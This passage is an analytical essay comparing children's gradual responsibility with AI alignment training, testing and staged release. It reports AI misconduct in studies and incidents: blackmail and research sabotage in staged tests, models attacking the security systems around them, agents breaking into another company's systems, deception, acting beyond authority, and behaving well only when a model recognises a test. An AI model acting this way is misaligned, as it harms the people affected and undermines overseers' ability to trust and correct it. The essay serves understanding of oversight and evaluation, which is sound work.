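Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This partly answers the worry that values learned from text won't survive reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning in this case was meant to make the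 model less harmful. A long period of training on tasks that reward cheating would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat there.

### How far post-training carries over

Other experiments show that late training can affect behavior beyond the examples used. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

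As in the experiments with crew dispatchers, the text a model was trained on earlier affects what it learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of their values, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

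Despite these successes, Lindsey (2026) is critical of alignment training in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of research plans from Anthropic published seven months after the work on reasons. Lindsey writes that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

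Both accounts can be true. Kutasov's and Chen's teams chose a known failure, tried many training sets and reported the ones that worked best. Lindsey describes what tends to happen across many attempts to shape a model's character, including those that failed. A developer who already knows what is wrong can often find late training that fixes it and carries over to related tests. But anyone relying on a model in unfamiliar situations may face failures nobody has identified, and Lindsey's judgment is more relevant to those, even though it isn't an experimental result.

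Lindsey adds that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. If so, a model's stated reasons will become a less complete guide to its decisions, and tests that score those reasons will be even weaker evidence of its conduct.

### Failures a missing childhood would predict

Human adults can also talk nobly and act badly, so the same failure in a model isn't by itself a sign that it lacked a childhood. If the lack of a childhood is the cause, a lesson given late should fail where the same lesson given early would have worked. The table compares this explanation with simpler ones.

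| Failure | Simpler explanation | Does a missing childhood predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lofty reasons that don't fit the choice | Training rewards impressive answers, and the scoring may create some of the mismatch | Not specifically, since people raised normally do this too |
| Blackmail in staged tests | Safety training covered conversations but hardly any work with tools | It would predict that late training can't fix this, but a small amount nearly did |
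| Narrow harmful training that spreads | Models apply a lesson to questions close to the examples | Perhaps, but good stories from the start of training didn't prevent it |
| Good conduct that depends on the AI's name | The training examples used one name | Yes, because the values belong to a character the model learned late |
| Character training that works only in narrow contexts | The training data lacked variety | Yes, if the same lessons would carry further when given early |

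The simpler explanation is strongest for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues traced it mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. When a model had emails to read and tools to use, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety exercises made the models improve faster on the tests, even though the tools had no use in the exercises. Similarly, a child who is polite at home but rude on a first visit to a restaurant needs practice in restaurants, and the rudeness doesn't imply that anything went wrong in infancy.

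Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution still answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which behaved much better. A person asked to use a different name at work wouldn't normally become more willing to sabotage the work. People may be more consistent partly because they learn their values as the same individual who later acts on them, whereas the model learned about the world first and about Claude afterwards.

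That is still a guess, because nobody in these experiments compared early and late training on the name. Early experience can matter even when later intervention succeeds. The Bucharest children benefited from families they joined at two, but most of them would surely have been better off with a family from birth. Minder and colleagues trained some models with moral comments from the first token and others with them only in midtraining, and these models would allow a direct test. Researchers could train both kinds on the same insecure code, change the assistant's name, and see whose conduct changed less.

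## Gradual responsibility in childhood and in AI deployment, 1975 to 2026

Even a good experiment can't prove what a model cares about, and parents can't be sure what their children care about either. Parents handle this uncertainty by giving a child a little responsibility, watching what happens, and then giving more.

In 1975 Barbara Rogoff and her colleagues published a survey of the ages at which adults give children duties, based on ethnographers' descriptions of 50 societies. Many duties, such as minding younger children, tending animals and doing household chores, most often began between the ages of five and seven. In one village in the Orinoco delta of Venezuela, according to Kagan, Herschkowitz and Herschkowitz, adults first ask children to cook, use a machete or feed large animals when they are six to eight years old, and rarely earlier.

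Societies give children responsibility at very different ages. LibreTexts' *Age* reports that children among the Kwara'ae of Oceania start looking after younger ones at about three, while middle-class American parents may not trust a child to do this until about ten.

### Goats before cattle

In *The chore curriculum*, the anthropologist David Lancy (2012) drew on about 1,600 reports on childhood to describe how children's work grows with their abilities. A toddler carries a cup from its mother to its father. A three-year-old brings home a stick or two of firewood, and by eight the same child may carry water and deliver messages. Later errands may involve fragile loads, strangers, or buying and selling.

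The steps in responsibility are clearest in herding. A Tuareg boy in the Sahara looks after one young goat at three, a herd of goats and a baby camel at ten, and a herd of camels at fifteen. He may help run a caravan in his twenties. Among the Chaga of Tanzania, a boy had to prove reliable with goats before adults let him take out the cattle.

Danger affects when children take on responsibility. Lancy writes that Ju/'hoansi children in southern Africa stay in camp until their late teens because the country is harsh and has predators, while the Huaorani of Ecuador are delighted when a three-year-old joins a trip to gather food.

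Children learn most of this work by watching and copying, often from older siblings, who also help care for them. Adults step in when a mistake would do serious damage. Bamana children in Mali are often keen to help in the fields before they can do so safely, so their parents steer them away from jobs where they might lose seed or damage the crop with a hoe. Some Mayan families criticise lazy children within their hearing to correct them, and in many societies adults beat children who neglect their chores.

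When a boy herds goats, a lost animal costs his family less than a lost cow would, and everyone can see that it's missing. Someone who has known him for years can tell whether he was careless, unlucky or lying, and can correct him accordingly. If he does well for long enough, he gets the cattle. His record with goats helps predict how he will do with cattle because the jobs are similar and the same boy does both.

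Lancy's evidence consists of illustrative cases, so it shows how adults commonly give children responsibility but not whether this makes children care more about others. Ochs and Izquierdo (2009) address that question more directly. They compared the Matsigenka of the Peruvian Amazon, Samoans and middle-class families in Los Angeles. They argue that everyday childrearing can help or hinder children in learning to turn their attention to other people, which compassion may depend on. This is plausible, but the three societies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of chores.

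### Graduated driving licences

Driving provides better measurements, because American states introduced graduated licences at different times. Under these licences, a teenager first drives only with a supervisor, then alone with limits on night driving, young passengers or both, and finally with a full licence. According to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011), all 50 states adopted such laws between 1996 and 2011, and fatal crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds fell by 8 to 14 percent as a result.

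Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall also looked at what happened when those teenagers got older. The State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011) summarises their study, which covered fatal crashes across the country from 1986 to 2007. The last column of the table compares programmes that limited both night driving and passengers with no such programme.

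| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people per year | Difference with a strong programme |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 26 percent lower |
| 17 | 36.9 | 9 percent lower; could be chance |
| 18 | 46.2 | 12 percent higher |
| 19 | 44.0 | 5 percent higher; could be chance |

For the four ages together, the rate was 3 percent lower, but the true effect could have been anything from an 8 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. According to MDedge, the researchers estimated that programmes of all strengths were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. If the programmes caused both changes, the increase at 18 offset about four-fifths of the reduction at 16.

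*Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011) quotes the researchers' explanation that supervised driving is "co-driving", and that teenagers can't learn what full responsibility for a car means until they drive alone, which the programmes delay by at least six months. Another possible explanation is that some teenagers wait until 18, when most states drop the restrictions, and then start driving alone with little practice. The rates also include everyone of a given age, even those who don't drive, so a law that only kept 16-year-olds off the road would lower their rate without making anyone a better driver.

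Some evidence suggests that graduated licensing does more than postpone crashes. New Jersey applies its rules to beginners up to 21, which removes most of the incentive to delay getting a licence, and a 2010 evaluation by Allan Williams and his colleagues found lower crash rates at both 17 and 18. Insurance Journal's *Older Teen Drivers Remain High Risk for Crashes Despite Graduated Licensing Laws* (2016) describes a national report which found that fatal crash rates had also fallen among drivers aged 18 to 20, though much less than among those aged 15 to 17. Cars and roads also changed over that period, so graduated licensing may not explain the decline.

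Limiting young beginner drivers' freedom clearly protects them while the limits last. It is still uncertain whether it makes them safer afterwards. The theory of co-driving gives a good reason to doubt it, because a parent in the passenger seat prevents crashes but also makes some of the decisions the learner will later have to make alone. Childhood may be a protected time for exploring, but a child protected from every consequence gets little practice at being responsible.

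### Staged release of AI models

AI developers began releasing models in stages for a different reason, which was to limit misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones to mass-produce deceptive text. It released bigger versions over the following months while looking for signs of misuse, and published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

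The staged release tested the public more than the model. Each stage also introduced a larger network instead of giving the same one more responsibility, like giving the goats to one boy and the cattle to his older brother. OpenAI couldn't take back a version once people had downloaded it. From 2020 it offered GPT-3 through its own servers instead, so it could restrict or withdraw access.

Developers now also test a model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the preparation of GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. The company then planned to give access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities for defensive work, first to a small group of testers and later to more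 users.

OpenAI tested models on very hard hacking tasks, with the surrounding security systems left as bait. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted those systems in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

OpenAI has also started to stage the training itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment. This is closer to having a child herd goats before cattle than the release of GPT-2 was, because the decision to proceed depends partly on how the models behave.

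*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a similar bargain explicit. It puts broad safety first, which includes letting humans oversee AI during the current stage of development (Fortune, 2026), and states that Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. A herd boy knows roughly what he has to do to get the cattle, but this aim doesn't specify how much evidence would earn how much freedom. Anthropic, which trains and sells Claude, also decides when Claude has earned more autonomy.

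### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

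*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on evaluations of how well it stayed within its authority and how well it reported what it had done. Parents would watch for the same two things in a teenager left in charge of the house. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model to date" four weeks earlier.

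The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned product because of how a model behaves, and that its tests can detect a decline from one version to the next. It can't show how many problems the tests miss. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model with advanced hacking skills could do harm inside the company, so keeping a model from the public doesn't remove all the risk.

### Shah's three stages

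Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thinks developers should copy the way parents hand over control to their children. In *Raising AI*, Shah (2026) proposes three stages and a nine-year plan for moving through them. During Conformity, a system with narrow abilities follows strict rules. During Consultation, as its abilities broaden, people explain their reasons and negotiate with it. During Collaboration, once it surpasses people in some areas, they treat it as a partner. Shah borrows only the structure of the parent-child relationship, without claiming that AI is conscious or a child, and regards parenting as the most demanding form of oversight people have practised.

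Shah argues that rules alone fail because a capable system finds ways around them. Shah's example is a military drone that attacks its own operator for blocking its mission and, when forbidden to do that, attacks the operator's communication tower. Shah notes that this may have been only a thought experiment, and the US Air Force colonel who made the story famous in 2023 later said that it was. The story illustrates the worry well but isn't evidence for it.

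The weakest part of the plan is its criterion for moving a system to the next stage. Shah describes stages that follow ability, whereas the Chaga boy got cattle because he had been reliable. If a system has bad values, it is more dangerous when it surpasses people than when it is weak, so greater ability calls for more caution until the system has also shown good conduct. OpenAI accordingly added safeguards when Astra turned out to be so capable. Shah presumably wouldn't give freedom to a system that was merely clever, since the method requires constant supervision, but the plan needs a test of conduct at each step.

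The stages also don't have to come in order. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that good values are more likely to develop in training if the company explains its reasons, but the company still insists on human oversight. Good parents likewise explain their reasons to a toddler long before they would negotiate a curfew with a teenager.

### Whether a model can earn trust

A parent gives more freedom to one child who has earned it, whereas a developer can run a million copies of a model at once. A teenager with a dangerous blind spot may crash one car, but every copy of a model has the same blind spots, and the same unusual input can trigger them everywhere on the same day. Copies can also combine their efforts. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acting together during a security evaluation broke into another company's systems, which contributed to the pause in training that Fortune's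 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes. A task that is low-stakes when one copy does it may therefore be high-stakes when all of them do it.

A model's good record also does not easily carry over to its successor. A 17-year-old is recognisably the person who drove carefully at 16, but a new model may have been trained differently, and even a little new training can change behaviour widely, as emergent misalignment shows. It would have been a mistake to trust GPT-6.1 Astra because of its predecessor's results. Users may not notice the difference, because a new version often has nearly the same name and does the same work.

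The third difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it was behaving well to pass. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a model's scores on routine tasks don't justify broad claims about its alignment. Children also behave better when they know someone is watching, but a parent sees a child tired, bored, angry and off guard over many years, and few children could keep up an act for that long.

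### Testing copies

The best reply on behalf of AI is that developers can test a model far more often than a parent can test a child. They can give thousands of copies the same temptation, change one detail and repeat the test, whereas a parent cannot replay the moment before a lie to see if a different question would have led the child to tell the truth.

The advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this record (at the usual 95 percent level) is given by

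$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A boy who has herded goats for 300 days without losing one might still have a 1 percent chance of losing one on any given day. A model that has passed three million tests probably fails no more than once in a million similar tasks, which is more assurance than any family gets about a child.

But if copies of that model carry out 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day. The formula also holds only if the tests resemble the real work and the model behaves the same way in both. If a model can tell tests from real work, three million passes show only that it behaves well when it recognises a test. Developers can make tests more realistic and compare how a model behaves with and without clues that it's being tested, but a capable model may notice clues they miss.

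Repeated testing therefore addresses the problem of inheritance well, because each new version can go through all the old tests before anyone relies on it. It also helps with the problem of many copies, if developers limit the total harm the copies could do together as well as what each may do. It helps least with a model that behaves well only when tested, so developers also need records of real work, starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm and someone can undo them. Even these records have limits, since a model whose goal was more freedom would have a reason to behave well until it got it.
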